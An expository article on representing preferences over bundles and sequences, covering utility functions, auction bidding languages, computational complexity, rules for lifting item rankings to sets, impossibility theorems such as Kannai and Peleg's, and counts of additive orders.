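# Representing preferences over sets and sequences

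## Why an order over combinations cannot simply be written down

A preference over combinations ranks sets or sequences of things rather than single things. An association needs one to elect a committee, a telecoms company to bid for a package of radio frequencies, and a delivery firm to decide the order in which it visits customers. Economists, computer scientists and social choice theorists (who study how groups reach decisions) try to represent such preferences in notations that let a person state them and a machine store and compute with them. This is difficult because there are very many combinations, and a combination is often worth more or less than the sum of its parts.

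Researchers in artificial intelligence came to the subject through goals. Brafman and Domshlak recount in *Preference Handling* that the designer of an early AI program gave it a goal, which it either reached or missed. This works for a puzzle but works poorly for a search for documents or products, because users don't know beforehand what is available. They may ask for too much and get nothing, or ask for too little and get a result that could have been much better. A user at a keyboard can at least revise the request, but someone who sends out an autonomous agent, on the web or on Mars, has to specify in advance how to judge outcomes, and a ranking of possible outcomes serves better than a single goal.

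### Orders and utility functions

The relation "at least as good as" on a finite set of alternatives is a preorder if it is reflexive (every alternative is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z). For any two alternatives x and y in a preorder, exactly one of four cases holds (Endriss, 2011, *Preference Representation*): x is better, y is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. A weak order is a preorder with no incomparable pairs, though it may contain ties. A strict order has neither incomparable pairs nor ties, so it ranks the alternatives from best to worst.

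A utility function assigns each alternative a number, with higher numbers for preferred alternatives. Every utility function yields a weak order, and every weak order on a finite set comes from infinitely many utility functions, since doubling all the numbers doesn't change their order. If only the order matters, the gap between 7 and 1 means no more than the gap between 2 and 1. But an auctioneer who adds up several bidders' values also needs the sizes of the gaps.

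Real preferences may not form a weak order. Endriss describes a coffee drinker who, for every k, cannot tell a cup with k grains of sugar from one with k + 1 and is indifferent between them. Indifference is transitive in a weak order, so this person would have to be indifferent between no sugar and a million grains. Theorists mostly accept the idealisation, because weak orders and utility functions are convenient to work with.

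### Bundles, sequences and a torch

A bundle is a set of items that someone receives together or that occur together. A sequence is an ordered list of items or events in which the same one can appear more than once, as when a patient takes the same medicine on several days.

Suppose that someone preparing for a power cut can get a torch (T), a pack of batteries (B) and a lantern that burns oil (L). Three items make eight bundles, counting the empty one, ∅. The person values them like this:

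| Bundle | ∅ | T | B | L | TL | BL | TB | TBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

A torch without batteries is nearly useless, and loose batteries are not much better, but together they are worth 10, while their separate values add up to 3. In *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, Nisan calls two sets with no item in common complementary if their union is worth more than the sum of their values, and substitutes if it is worth less. The torch and batteries are therefore complements. The lantern and the working torch are substitutes, because they are worth 7 and 10 separately but only 12 together, as a second source of light adds little. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) give an example of each in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*. A diner might pay $40 for a fine steak with a bottle of Château Lafite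 but $10 for either alone, and a shopper might pay $10 for a red shirt or a blue one but only $10 for both.

The marginal value of an item is what it adds to the things already held. The lantern adds 7 for someone who has nothing, only the torch, or only the batteries, but it adds 2 for someone who has both the torch and the batteries. Torch and lantern look unrelated when the buyer has nothing, because their separate values, 1 and 7, sum to the value of the pair, 8. They become substitutes once the buyer has the batteries. The torch alone then adds 8 and the lantern alone adds 7, but together they add only 10. Lehmann and colleagues warn that a valuation can likewise show no complements until the buyer already holds certain items. So testing items two at a time, starting from nothing, does not reveal how they interact.

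A set can also represent rival outcomes, one of which will be drawn by chance. As a bundle, {T, B} is worth 10 and beats the lantern, but a draw from it gives either a torch without batteries or batteries without a torch, which is worse than the lantern.

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) show in *Ranking Sets of Objects* that the ranking of sets depends on what the sets represent. Suppose we know only that x is better than y, and we want to rank {x, y} against {x} and {y}. If the person gets everything in the set, the pair comes first when both items are desirable, last when both are a nuisance, and in between when only x is welcome. If chance draws one item, the pair lies in between for anyone who maximises expected utility, level with {y} for someone who looks only at the worst case, and level with {x} for someone who looks only at the best. If the person can choose from the set later,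 {x, y} is as good as {x}, or better if freedom of choice has value in itself. Someone who ranks sets by that freedom alone would also put {x} level with {y}. These interpretations are all sensible, and together they give six different rankings of the same three sets.

### The count

Three items form eight bundles, whose utilities fit in a table. Each further item doubles the number of bundles, since it can be added to or left out of every earlier one, so n items give 2ⁿ bundles. These can be strictly ordered in (2ⁿ)! ways, where the exclamation mark stands for the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to that number. This comes to 40,320 orders for three items and about 2.1 × 10¹³ for four. Allowing ties raises the count for three items to 545,835 weak orders.

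With b bits, a notation can distinguish at most 2ᵇ orders, so the number of bits needed to identify any one order is at least the base-two logarithm of the number of possible orders.

| Items | Bundles | Space to name one strict order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 bits |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,769 bits |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.4 megabytes |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10¹² | 5 terabytes |

Restricting the size of the sets helps only a little. Endriss counts 120 possible committees of three from ten candidates, and about 6.7 × 10¹⁹⁸ strict orders of those committees. The number of sequences also grows quickly. Ten tasks can be arranged in 3,628,800 sequences, and storing one strict order over all of them takes about 9 megabytes. If repetition is allowed, choosing among four moves at each of ten steps gives 1,048,576 sequences, as many as the possible bundles from twenty items.

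In *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014) consider a shopper choosing from an online catalogue of digital cameras, each with tens of features. If every feature is binary, n features allow up to 2ⁿ cameras. No person can compare that many options, and many machines lack the space to store the comparisons. Pigozzi et al. add that even if the comparisons could be stored, there would be no practical way to check that they form an order or to find the best camera.

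A cleverer notation cannot make most orders much shorter to write down. For ten items, a table that gives each bundle its rank uses 1,024 entries of 10 bits, or 10,240 bits, which is already close to the minimum of 8,769. (A list of every pair in which one bundle beats another is far more wasteful, with 523,776 pairs.) Any language that can describe every order needs at least 8,769 bits for some orders and close to that for nearly all, because there are far fewer short descriptions than orders. Whatever the language, fewer than one order in 500,000 can have a description that saves even 20 of the 8,769 bits.

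A compact language therefore assumes that people's actual preferences belong to a small and orderly part of all the possible ones. Brafman and Domshlak find this order in the attributes of things. If cameras were just camera23 and camera75, nobody would expect a short formula for their values. But when a buyer prefers blue cars to red ones whatever the brand, one statement settles the comparison between a blue and a red Toyota, a blue and a red BMW, and so on. Languages differ in the regularity they assume. Adding up one value per item assumes that no item's contribution depends on the others, which is false for the torch and its batteries. Conditional statements allow some dependence, but they are short only when there is not too much of it.

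### Yardsticks for a representation

Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, judge preference languages by their expressive power, their succinctness, the computational complexity of using them, the ease of eliciting preferences in them, and their closeness to the way people think. Using a language involves at least two tasks, each with its own complexity: comparing two given alternatives and finding the best one.

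A language's expressive power is the range of orders or utility functions it can represent. In two notations used in auctions, a bidder submits atomic bids, each naming a bundle and a price. The auctioneer may accept any number of non-overlapping bids joined with OR, at the sum of their prices, but only one of the bids joined with XOR. OR bids cannot represent the torch example, because valuing the bundle TB at 10 and the lantern at 7 makes the full set worth at least 17, not 12. Nisan proves that OR bids represent exactly the valuations without substitutes, and that XOR bids represent every valuation in which the empty bundle is worth nothing and adding items never lowers the value. XOR can therefore represent the torch example, but it needs seven atomic bids, one for each non-empty bundle, so it is no more compact than the table.

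Succinctness compares the lengths of representations in two languages, over the utility functions that both can express. Endriss calls language A at least as succinct as language B if every expression in B has an equivalent in A whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the original length. XOR's worst case is a very simple valuation, in which a bidder values each of m items at 1 and any bundle at the number of its items. Expressing it takes m atomic bids with OR but about 2ᵐ with XOR, so twenty items need 20 bids with OR and more than a million with XOR. Nisan generally expects a language that can express more to be harder to handle. Chevaleyre and colleagues would often accept less expressive power, and would ideally use a language that expresses exactly the preferences of interest.

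The number of possible orders also limits elicitation, the process of learning preferences from whoever holds them. The answer to "do you prefer this bundle to that one?" carries at most one bit, so a questioner who can assume nothing about a strict order over the bundles of ten items needs at least some 8,770 such questions in the worst case. At ten seconds each, they would take about 24 hours. Chevaleyre and colleagues make the same point about a referendum on ten yes-or-no issues, where no voter would rank all 1,024 outcomes. A few questions are enough only when each answer settles many comparisons, which again requires the preferences to have structure.

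### Costs of computation

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by how the effort of solving them grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length. NP contains those in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Is there a round trip through these towns of at most this length?" belongs to NP, because a suitable route proves that the answer is yes. Proving that no such route exists can be much harder. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, but proving that none was shorter took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

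A problem is in coNP if its no answers have short certificates. If any two bundles are easy to compare, one example is whether a given bundle is the best of those on offer, since a single better bundle proves that it is not. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains problems that put one search inside another, such as whether there is a bundle containing a torch that no bundle on offer beats. Checking a proposed bundle then requires ruling out every rival. PSPACE contains every problem that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, and it includes all the other classes. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

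Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems lie outside P. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that they do at 96% in late November 2026. A stronger belief, the exponential-time hypothesis, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for n variables and some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The running time is still far above any polynomial, and Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm brings nothing new for finding the shortest round trip. "NP-complete" therefore means that no polynomial algorithm is known,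 and does not by itself mean that the running time must be fully exponential.

Some preference languages make it hard to compare bundles but easy to find the best one, and others do the reverse. In the OR language, a bundle's value is the highest total of any set of non-overlapping atomic bids inside it. Endriss (2009) shows in *Bidding Languages* that deciding whether this total reaches a given figure is NP-complete. Finding a best bundle is easy, however, because extra items never lower the value, so one can take every item. In a list of weighted conditions, a bundle's value is the sum of the weights of the conditions it meets, which is easy to compute. If every condition concerns one item, finding the best bundle is easy too, because each item can be decided separately. But once conditions can mention two items, such as "the torch but not the lantern", Endriss shows that deciding whether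 any bundle reaches a given total is NP-complete.

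## Deriving an order on sets from a ranking of single items

A ranking of ten items takes about 22 bits to write down, compared with nearly 8,800 for a strict order on the sets they form. In many methods, people therefore rank only single items, and a fixed rule turns that ranking into an order on sets. Computer scientists call this lifting the ranking. Maly (2022), in *Ranking Sets of Objects: The Complexity of Avoiding Impossibility Results*, traces the idea back to antiquity, when scholars began using the order of letters to sort words.

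Deriving an order on sets from a ranking of single items saves effort but loses information. Two people who rank the items the same way get the same order on sets, even if they feel differently about combinations. The choice of rule therefore determines most of the comparisons between sets.

In this section, numbers stand for items, and higher numbers stand for better items. A ≻ B means set A is better than set B, A ~ B means they are equally good, and A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B. All sets are non-empty.

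### Lifting rules

The simplest rules compare sets by a single member of each. The best-member rule suits someone who will choose from the set later, and the worst-member rule suits a very cautious person who faces a random draw. Both leave many ties. A best-then-worst rule breaks ties between sets with the same best member by comparing their worst members.

A lexicographic rule compares the best members of two sets, then the second best, and so on until it finds a difference. It needs a convention for when one set runs out of members first. If the sets list possible outcomes, the smaller set should rank higher, because any further member of the larger set is a worse outcome that might happen. The larger set should rank higher if the sets are bundles of welcome items, since it contains more of them.

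Other rules compare two sets only when the evidence is clear, and leave the remaining pairs incomparable:

- Fishburn's rule puts A above B if every item found only in A is better than every shared item, every shared item is better than every item found only in B, and every item found only in A is better than every item found only in B.
- Gärdenfors's rule ignores the shared items when neither set contains the other, and requires only that A's own items all beat B's own items. If one set contains the other, the extra items must all be better, or all be worse, than every member of the smaller set.
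- The min-and-max preorder puts A at least level with B if A's best member is at least as good as B's best member and A's worst member is at least as good as B's worst member.

Maly illustrates several of these ideas on a family of six sets built from four items. The rules order that family as follows.

| Rule | Order on the six sets |
|---|---|
| Best member | {4} ~ {3,4} ~ {2,4} ~ {1,4} ~ {1,2,4} ≻ {2} |
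| Worst member | {4} ≻ {3,4} ≻ {2,4} ~ {2} ≻ {1,4} ~ {1,2,4} |
| Best, then worst | {4} ≻ {3,4} ≻ {2,4} ≻ {1,4} ~ {1,2,4} ≻ {2} |
| Lexicographic, shorter set wins | {4} ≻ {3,4} ≻ {2,4} ≻ {1,2,4} ≻ {1,4} ≻ {2} |
| Lexicographic, longer set wins | {3,4} ≻ {1,2,4} ≻ {2,4} ≻ {1,4} ≻ {4} ≻ {2} |
| Fishburn | {4} is above all others; {2,4} ≻ {2}; {3,4} ≻ {2}; {2,4} ≻ {1,2,4}; the other 7 of the 15 pairs are incomparable |
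| Gärdenfors | {4} ≻ {3,4} ≻ {2,4}, which is above {2}, {1,4} and {1,2,4}; those three are incomparable with one another |
| Min-and-max | {4} ≻ {3,4} ≻ {2,4} ≻ {1,4} ~ {1,2,4}, and {2,4} ≻ {2}; {2} is incomparable with {1,4} and {1,2,4} |

The two lexicographic rules differ most in where they rank {4}. It comes first if the items in a set are things that might happen, and second to last if they are things the person will receive.

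Fishburn's rule applies to elections in which several candidates tie and someone then picks one of them. Endriss, in his 2011 lecture *Ranking Sets of Objects*, asks when a voter can be sure that one tied set is at least as good as another. A voter who knows nothing about the tie-breaker can be sure only if every member of one set is at least as good as every member of the other, which is a rule due to Kelly. A voter who knows that the tie-breaker will pick her own favourite from a fixed ranking can be sure in more cases, which are exactly those given by Fishburn's rule. For example, {2,4} is sure to be at least as good as {1,2,4}, because the tie-breaker picks the same winner from both unless her favourite is 1, the voter's worst outcome. But {3,4} is not sure to be at least as good as {2,4}. If the tie-breaker ranks 3 first, then 4, then 2, she picks 3 from {3,4} and 4 from {2,4}, and the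 voter prefers 4.

Gärdenfors's rule does put {3,4} above {2,4}, but it is not always transitive. *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (Chang, 2026) gives a counterexample with partly ranked items. Transitivity can also fail with four fully ranked items. The rule gives {2,4} ≻ {2,3} and {2,3} ≻ {1,3}, but it cannot compare {2,4} with {1,3}.

### Four axioms

Instead of proposing rules one by one, economists list properties that a lifted order ought to have and ask which orders have them. Four of these axioms matter most here:

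- Extension rule: if item x is better than item y, then {x} ≻ {y}.
- Dominance: adding an item better than every member of a set improves the set, and adding one worse than every member worsens it.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, and x belongs to neither set, then A with x added is at least as good as B with x added.
- Strict independence: under the same conditions, A with x added is still strictly better than B with x added.

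The extension rule is reasonable under every reading of a set except pure freedom of choice.

Dominance is a reasonable axiom when chance will draw one outcome from the set. If all members are equally likely, the value of the set is the average of their values, which a new best member raises and a new worst member lowers. The axiom does not suit bundles of useful things, because someone who owned the oil lantern would have to count a free, lower-ranked torch as a loss. It also does not suit sets from which a person will choose, since they can ignore an extra bad option.

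Independence, by contrast, suits bundles. If the values of the items add up, a new item adds the same amount to both bundles, so even strict independence holds. Independence can fail if items interact. For example, the lantern is worth more than the batteries, but someone who also gets the torch prefers the batteries, which make the torch work.

Ranking sets by their average value can also violate independence. The set {3}, a certain prize of £3, ranks above {1, 4}, an even draw between £1 and £4 that averages £2.50. Adding a prize of £0 to both sets reverses the ranking, because {0, 3} averages £1.50 and {0, 1, 4} averages about £1.67. Barberà and colleagues report Peter Fishburn's explanation of the tension between the axioms, which is that dominance tends to exclude rankings by total value and independence tends to exclude rankings by average value.

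Both axioms still look plausible under what economists call complete uncertainty, where a person knows the possible outcomes of each action but has no probabilities for them. The person therefore cannot compute an average, and it seems natural that adding the same possible outcome to two actions should not reverse a preference between them. Maly gives another case, a committee in which nobody knows how much influence each member will have.

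### Three items: Barberà and Pattanaik's theorem

Salvador Barberà and Prasanta Pattanaik proved in 1984 that when there are at least three items, no ranking of all their non-empty sets satisfies both dominance and strict independence.

The proof compares {1,2,3} with {1,3} in two ways. Item 2 is better than item 1, so dominance gives {1,2} ≻ {1}, and adding 3 to both sets gives {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3} by strict independence. Item 2 is also worse than item 3, so dominance gives {3} ≻ {2,3}, and adding 1 to both sets gives {1,3} ≻ {1,2,3}. Each set would then be strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

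This argument uses neither transitivity nor completeness, so allowing incomparable pairs does not help. It uses dominance only to compare single items with pairs, a weak version that economists call simple dominance.

Ordinary independence avoids the contradiction. With it, the same two steps show only that {1,2,3} ≽ {1,3} and {1,3} ≽ {1,2,3}, so the two sets are tied. Barberà and colleagues give a weak order that satisfies both axioms for three items: {3} ≻ {2,3} ≻ {1,3} ~ {2} ~ {1,2,3} ≻ {1,2} ≻ {1}. The tie between {1,2,3} and {1,3} means that the middle item makes no difference once the best and worst items are present.

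### Six items: Kannai and Peleg's theorem

In 1984, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that no weak order on the non-empty subsets of a set of six or more items satisfies both dominance and independence.

They first show that every set ranks equally with the pair of its worst and best members. This is obvious for sets of one or two items. Let A be a larger set with worst member w and best member b. If we start from {w} and add the other members except b, from worst to best, each one is better than everything already there. By dominance, the set improves at every step, so A without b is better than {w}. Adding b to both sets gives A ≽ {w, b} by independence. If we instead start from {b} and add the other members except w, from best to worst, the set gets worse at every step, so {b} is better than A without w. Adding w to both gives {w, b} ≽ A. Hence A ~ {w, b}.

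Now compare {2,5} with {3}. Because a weak order compares every pair, either {2,5} ≻ {3} or {3} ≽ {2,5}.

Suppose {2,5} ≻ {3}. Adding 6 to both sets gives {2,5,6} ≽ {3,6}. Each of these sets ranks equally with any set that has the same worst and best members, so {2,3,4,5,6} ≽ {3,4,5,6}. But the larger set adds a new worst item, 2, to the smaller one, so by dominance it is strictly worse.

Suppose instead that {3} ≽ {2,5}. Dominance gives {4} ≻ {3,4} ≻ {3}, so {4} ≻ {2,5}. Adding 1 to both sets gives {1,4} ≽ {1,2,5}, and filling in the middle items gives {1,2,3,4} ≽ {1,2,3,4,5}. But {1,2,3,4,5} adds a new best item, 5, to {1,2,3,4}, so by dominance it is strictly better. Both cases end in a contradiction.

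With more than six items, the same argument applies to any six of them. Taradas Bandyopadhyay showed in 1988 that suitable weak orders exist for five or fewer items.

### Leaving pairs incomparable

Kannai and Peleg's proof needs a weak order only where it assumes that {2,5} and {3} are comparable. Someone who can accept incomparable pairs can use the min-and-max preorder, which satisfies the extension rule, dominance and independence on every family of sets.

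The 63 non-empty subsets of six items form 1,953 pairs. This preorder leaves 396 of those pairs, about a fifth, incomparable, and it treats the two sets as equal in another 198. For example, it does not rank getting item 2 for certain against a draw between items 1 and 6, and it treats that draw as equal to a draw from all six items.

A preorder can compare more pairs than the min-and-max preorder does, but Maly notes that any preorder on all the non-empty sets that satisfies dominance and independence must agree with every comparison the min-and-max preorder makes. Barberà and colleagues add a requirement called neutrality, under which only the relative positions of the items matter, not which items they are. With four or more items, the min-and-max preorder is then the only one that satisfies the axioms.

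### Dropping or weakening an axiom

If independence is dropped, several weak orders satisfy dominance, including the best-then-worst rule. However, adding the same item to two sets can then reverse the preference between them. For example, the best-then-worst rule ranks {1,3} above {2} because 3 is better than 2. When 4 is added to both sets, their best members are the same, so the rule compares their worst members and ranks {2,4} above {1,3,4}.

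Dropping dominance instead leaves orders that suit bundles. One is the lexicographic rule that ranks the longer set higher when the other runs out of items. It satisfies strict independence because it depends only on the items that the two sets do not share, and adding the same new item to both sets does not change those.

A milder change is to replace dominance with simple dominance. Barberà and Pattanaik showed that weak orders can satisfy both simple dominance and independence. However, Barberà and colleagues prove that every such order still ranks each set equal to the pair of its best and worst members, so the middle items still don't affect the ranking. They also describe rules that judge a set by its middle member, or its middle two, so that {1,2,4} ranks equal to {2}. These rules satisfy a restricted kind of independence, in which a new best item and a new worst item are added together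 to both sets.

Because there are so many possible variations, Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, used a computer to search them. They first proved that, for a broad class of axioms, if no order satisfies the axioms for some number of items, none does for any larger number. If an order did satisfy them for a larger collection, one could delete items, and the order on the remaining sets would still satisfy them. This argument works for axioms about all sets and items, such as dominance and independence, but not for an axiom that mentions the complete collection of items, because deleting an item changes what that axiom is about.

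Checking one small size is therefore enough to establish a contradiction for all larger collections. Six items form 63 non-empty sets, which allow about 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ weak orders, too many to try. Geist and Endriss instead used a true-or-false variable for each statement of the form "A is at least as good as B" for sets or "x is at least as good as y" for items, 4,005 in all. They wrote the axioms as conditions on these variables and ran a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that meet every condition. The solver confirmed Kannai and Peleg's theorem in about five seconds.

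They then tested every combination of 20 axioms for up to eight items, nearly 8.5 million cases. At a second per case this would have taken about 100 days, but the search took about a day because many results follow from others, since a contradictory list of axioms stays contradictory when more are added. It found 84 minimal impossibilities, in which removing any axiom or any item makes the axioms consistent.

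Several of these results limit the ways to avoid the contradiction in Kannai and Peleg's theorem. If a person is uncertainty-averse, meaning that they prefer a middle item for certain to a draw between a better and a worse one, dominance and independence contradict each other once there are four items, even if some pairs are allowed to be incomparable. The same happens if the person always prefers the draw, so the min-and-max preorder works only for someone with no settled attitude to such gambles. Geist and Endriss also found weaker forms of independence that still lead to a contradiction, though only with eight or more items.

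Some form of independence appears in 83 of the 84 impossibilities. The exception is trivial, because it combines the preference for certainty with the preference for the draw. Dominance is less essential, because Geist and Endriss found contradictions without it, including one with five items. Independence is therefore the natural axiom to give up for anyone who wants to keep as many of the others as possible.

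The search also settled a published mistake. In 2000, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu stated that four axioms single out the rule that compares worst members first and best members second, and Barberà and colleagues repeated the theorem in their survey. Ricardo Arlegi pointed out in 2003 that this rule violates independence, one of the four. Geist and Endriss showed that no transitive relation satisfies all four once there are four items. Their proof is short:

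- Uncertainty aversion gives {3} ≻ {2,4}, and adding 1 gives {1,3} ≽ {1,2,4}.
- Simple dominance gives {1,2} ≻ {1}, and adding 4 gives {1,2,4} ≽ {1,4}.
- The fourth axiom states that adding a better item to a bad one beats adding a less good item to it, so {1,4} ≻ {1,3}.
- The last two steps together give {1,2,4} ≻ {1,3}, which contradicts the first.

### Ordering only some of the sets

Both impossibility theorems assume that the order ranks every non-empty set. In practice, many sets never arise, since a committee may have a fixed size and a bundle may have to fit a budget. If all the sets are committees of three, dominance and independence hold automatically, because adding a member always produces a committee of four, which the order doesn't rank. The two axioms therefore don't help rank the committees.

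Removing a single set is sometimes enough to make the axioms compatible. Maly reports that for six items, leaving out {1,2} allows a weak order that satisfies dominance, independence and the extension rule. Leaving out a set that contains both 1 and 6 does not help, because Kannai and Peleg's proof uses no such set. For three items, leaving out {3} makes even strict independence possible, with the order {2,3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3} ≻ {1,2} ≻ {1}.

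Maly studied how hard it is to tell whether a given family of sets allows a suitable order. The difficulty arises because how a person ranks two sets can depend on which other sets are in the family. Suppose a strict order has to rank {3} and {2,3,4} while satisfying dominance and strict independence. If the family also contains {1}, {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4}, then {2,3,4} must rank above {3}. Otherwise, adding 1 to both sets would give {1,3} ≻ {1,2,3,4}. But dominance gives {1,2} ≻ {1}, so adding 3 gives {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3}, and dominance also gives {1,2,3,4} ≻ {1,2,3}, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image group of sets containing 5 instead of 1 requires {3} ≻ {2,3,4}, so no suitable order exists if the family contains both groups.

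Maly used such forced comparisons to translate logical formulas into families of sets. Each variable corresponds to a pair of sets, and it is true or false depending on which set the order ranks higher. Further sets create a cycle whenever these truth values do not satisfy the formula. The family has a suitable order exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether such an order exists is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution.

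The results depend on whether the family of sets has to work for one item ranking or for all of them. A shop helping one customer needs to handle only that customer's ranking. The organisers of an election have to choose a method before they see the ballots, so they need a family that works for every ranking. In the table below, a partial order may leave pairs of sets incomparable but has no ties between different sets. All the results also assume dominance.

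| A suitable order must exist for | Weak order, independence | Weak order, strict independence | Partial order, strict independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given item ranking | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Every item ranking | complete for the second level | complete for the second level | coNP-complete |
| At least one item ranking | left open by Maly | NP-complete | NP-complete |

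Here "the second level" means the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The problem for all item rankings belongs there because it involves deciding whether, for every ranking of the items, there exists an order on the sets. Allowing some pairs of sets to be incomparable makes the problem easier both for a single given ranking and for all rankings, but it becomes easy only for a single given ranking.

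A suitable weak order may be hard to find even when one is guaranteed to exist. Maly proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can construct such an order for every family guaranteed to have one, assuming that coNP differs from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as most complexity theorists believe.

These results measure complexity relative to the length of a full list of the sets. A short description, such as a formula that the allowed committees must satisfy, can specify exponentially many sets. Maly considers families described by Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Deciding whether a weak order exists for one given item ranking is then NEXP-complete, and deciding whether one exists for every ranking is NEXP-hard. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which certificates and the time to check them may grow exponentially. NEXP-hard problems provably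 have no polynomial-time algorithm.

But circuits are a worst case, because they can describe very irregular families. Maly, Truszczyński and Woltran showed in 2019 that if the items are points in a network and the allowed sets are the connected groups of points, the question for every ranking can be answered in polynomial time under strict independence. A designer who can choose the family therefore has good reason to choose a regular one.

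### When the lifting rule changes

In all of these results, the lifting rule stays fixed while the items or sets vary. Chang considers people who keep the same ranking of outcomes but change how they lift it. In the example, taken from an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when outcomes are described by the number of survivors, and the gamble when they are described by the number of deaths.

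The ranking of outcomes is the same under both descriptions, with 600 survivors better than 200 and 200 better than none. Chang suggests that the wording changes the lifting rule. People who compare the worst outcomes prefer {200} to {0, 600}, and people who compare the best outcomes prefer {0, 600}. This account leaves out the probabilities, which the participants knew, so it shows only that a change of rule could produce the reversal.

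Chang proves that a change of rule cannot always be reproduced by changing the item ranking. Suppose that two rules both rank single-item sets exactly as the items themselves, and that switching rules always has the same effect as changing the ranking. The single-item sets keep their order when the rule changes, so the ranking cannot have changed, and the two rules must be the same. A system that records only someone's ranking of outcomes would therefore miss a change of rule. Chang also builds a formal logic in which formulas can refer to the current rule and switch to another, and proves that its axioms yield all the valid formulas and no others.

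The logic can express any rule that first-order logic can define, that is, any rule stated with "and", "not", "every" and "some" about individual items and their membership of the two sets. Not all such rules produce a preorder on sets from a preorder on items, as Gärdenfors's rule shows, and Chang proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a rule preserves transitivity. However, a rule always produces a reflexive and transitive relation if it uses a list of tests and makes B at least as good as A exactly when B passes every test that A passes. The best-member rule has this form, with one test for each item z, which a set passes if it contains something at least as good as z. Fishburn's rule also has this form, with a more complicated pair of tests.

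## Adding up the values of items

People who can put a number on each item give more information than the ranking that a lifting rule uses. An additive utility function assigns each item i a weight wᵢ and values a set at the sum of its members' weights. The empty set, which counts as a set from here on, has value 0. A negative weight means that the person would rather not have the item.

With ten items, ten weights replace a table of 1,024 utilities. To compare two bundles, one can ignore the items they share and add up the weights of the rest, which takes fewer than ten additions.

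An order is additive if some additive function represents it, even if the person's own valuation is not a sum. For example, a person might value a bundle at the square root of its total weight. Two items with weights 9 and 16 are then worth 3 and 4 separately but only 5 together, so they are substitutes. The order is still additive because taking square roots never changes which of two totals is larger, so comparing total weights is enough to choose a bundle.

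The order in the torch example is not additive. The lantern is better than the torch, so an additive function would need w_L > w_T. But the torch with batteries is better than the lantern with batteries, so it would also need w_T + w_B > w_L + w_B. Cancelling w_B leaves w_T > w_L, which contradicts the first inequality.

### How few orders are additive

Suppose a person wants each of three items and ranks them 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1. The only comparison this leaves open in an additive order is whether {3} beats {1,2}. If the items have weights 1, 2 and 4, {3} ranks higher, but if they have weights 2, 3 and 4, {1,2} does, so there are two additive orders without ties. The number grows quickly with more items. The second column below gives the counts from *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

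| Items | Additive orders for one ranking of welcome items | All additive orders | All strict orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 96 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 14 | 5,376 | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 516 | 1,981,440 | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |
| 6 | 124,187 | 5.7 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ |
| 7 | 214,580,603 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.9 × 10²¹⁵ |

The second column shows how many additive orders are compatible with a single ranking of the items. For seven welcome items there are more than 214 million, so two people who agree on the ranking can still order the sets differently. One of these orders is the lexicographic rule that favours the longer set. It gives the items weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, from the lowest-ranked item up. Each item outweighs all the lower ones together, so the set with the best unshared item ranks higher.

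The third column multiplies the second by n!, the number of ways to rank the items, and by 2ⁿ, because each item may be welcome or unwelcome. An unwelcome item creates no new kind of order, since its absence acts like a welcome item. For three items, 1 in 420 strict orders is additive, and for four items, about 1 in 3.9 billion is.

Most of those strict orders are strange, as they may rank a bundle below one of its own parts even when every item is welcome. A fairer comparison keeps only the orders in which adding an item always improves a bundle. There are 48 of these for three items and 1,680,384 for four, according to OEIS's *Number of total orders extending inclusion on P({1,...,n})*. For three items, 12 of the 48 are additive, and the torch order is among the other 36. For four items, 336 are additive, or about 1 in 5,000.

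Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011) describe additive orders geometrically in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders*. A list of n weights is a point in n-dimensional space. For any two sets with no item in common, a flat surface through the origin separates the points where one set has the larger total from the points where the other does. Two points represent the same order if they lie on the same side of every surface, so each region between the surfaces corresponds to one order. Ten items give 29,524 surfaces, which divide the space into fewer than 2¹¹⁷ regions. Identifying a strict additive order on the bundles of ten items therefore takes at most 117 bits, compared with 8,769 bits for an arbitrary strict order.

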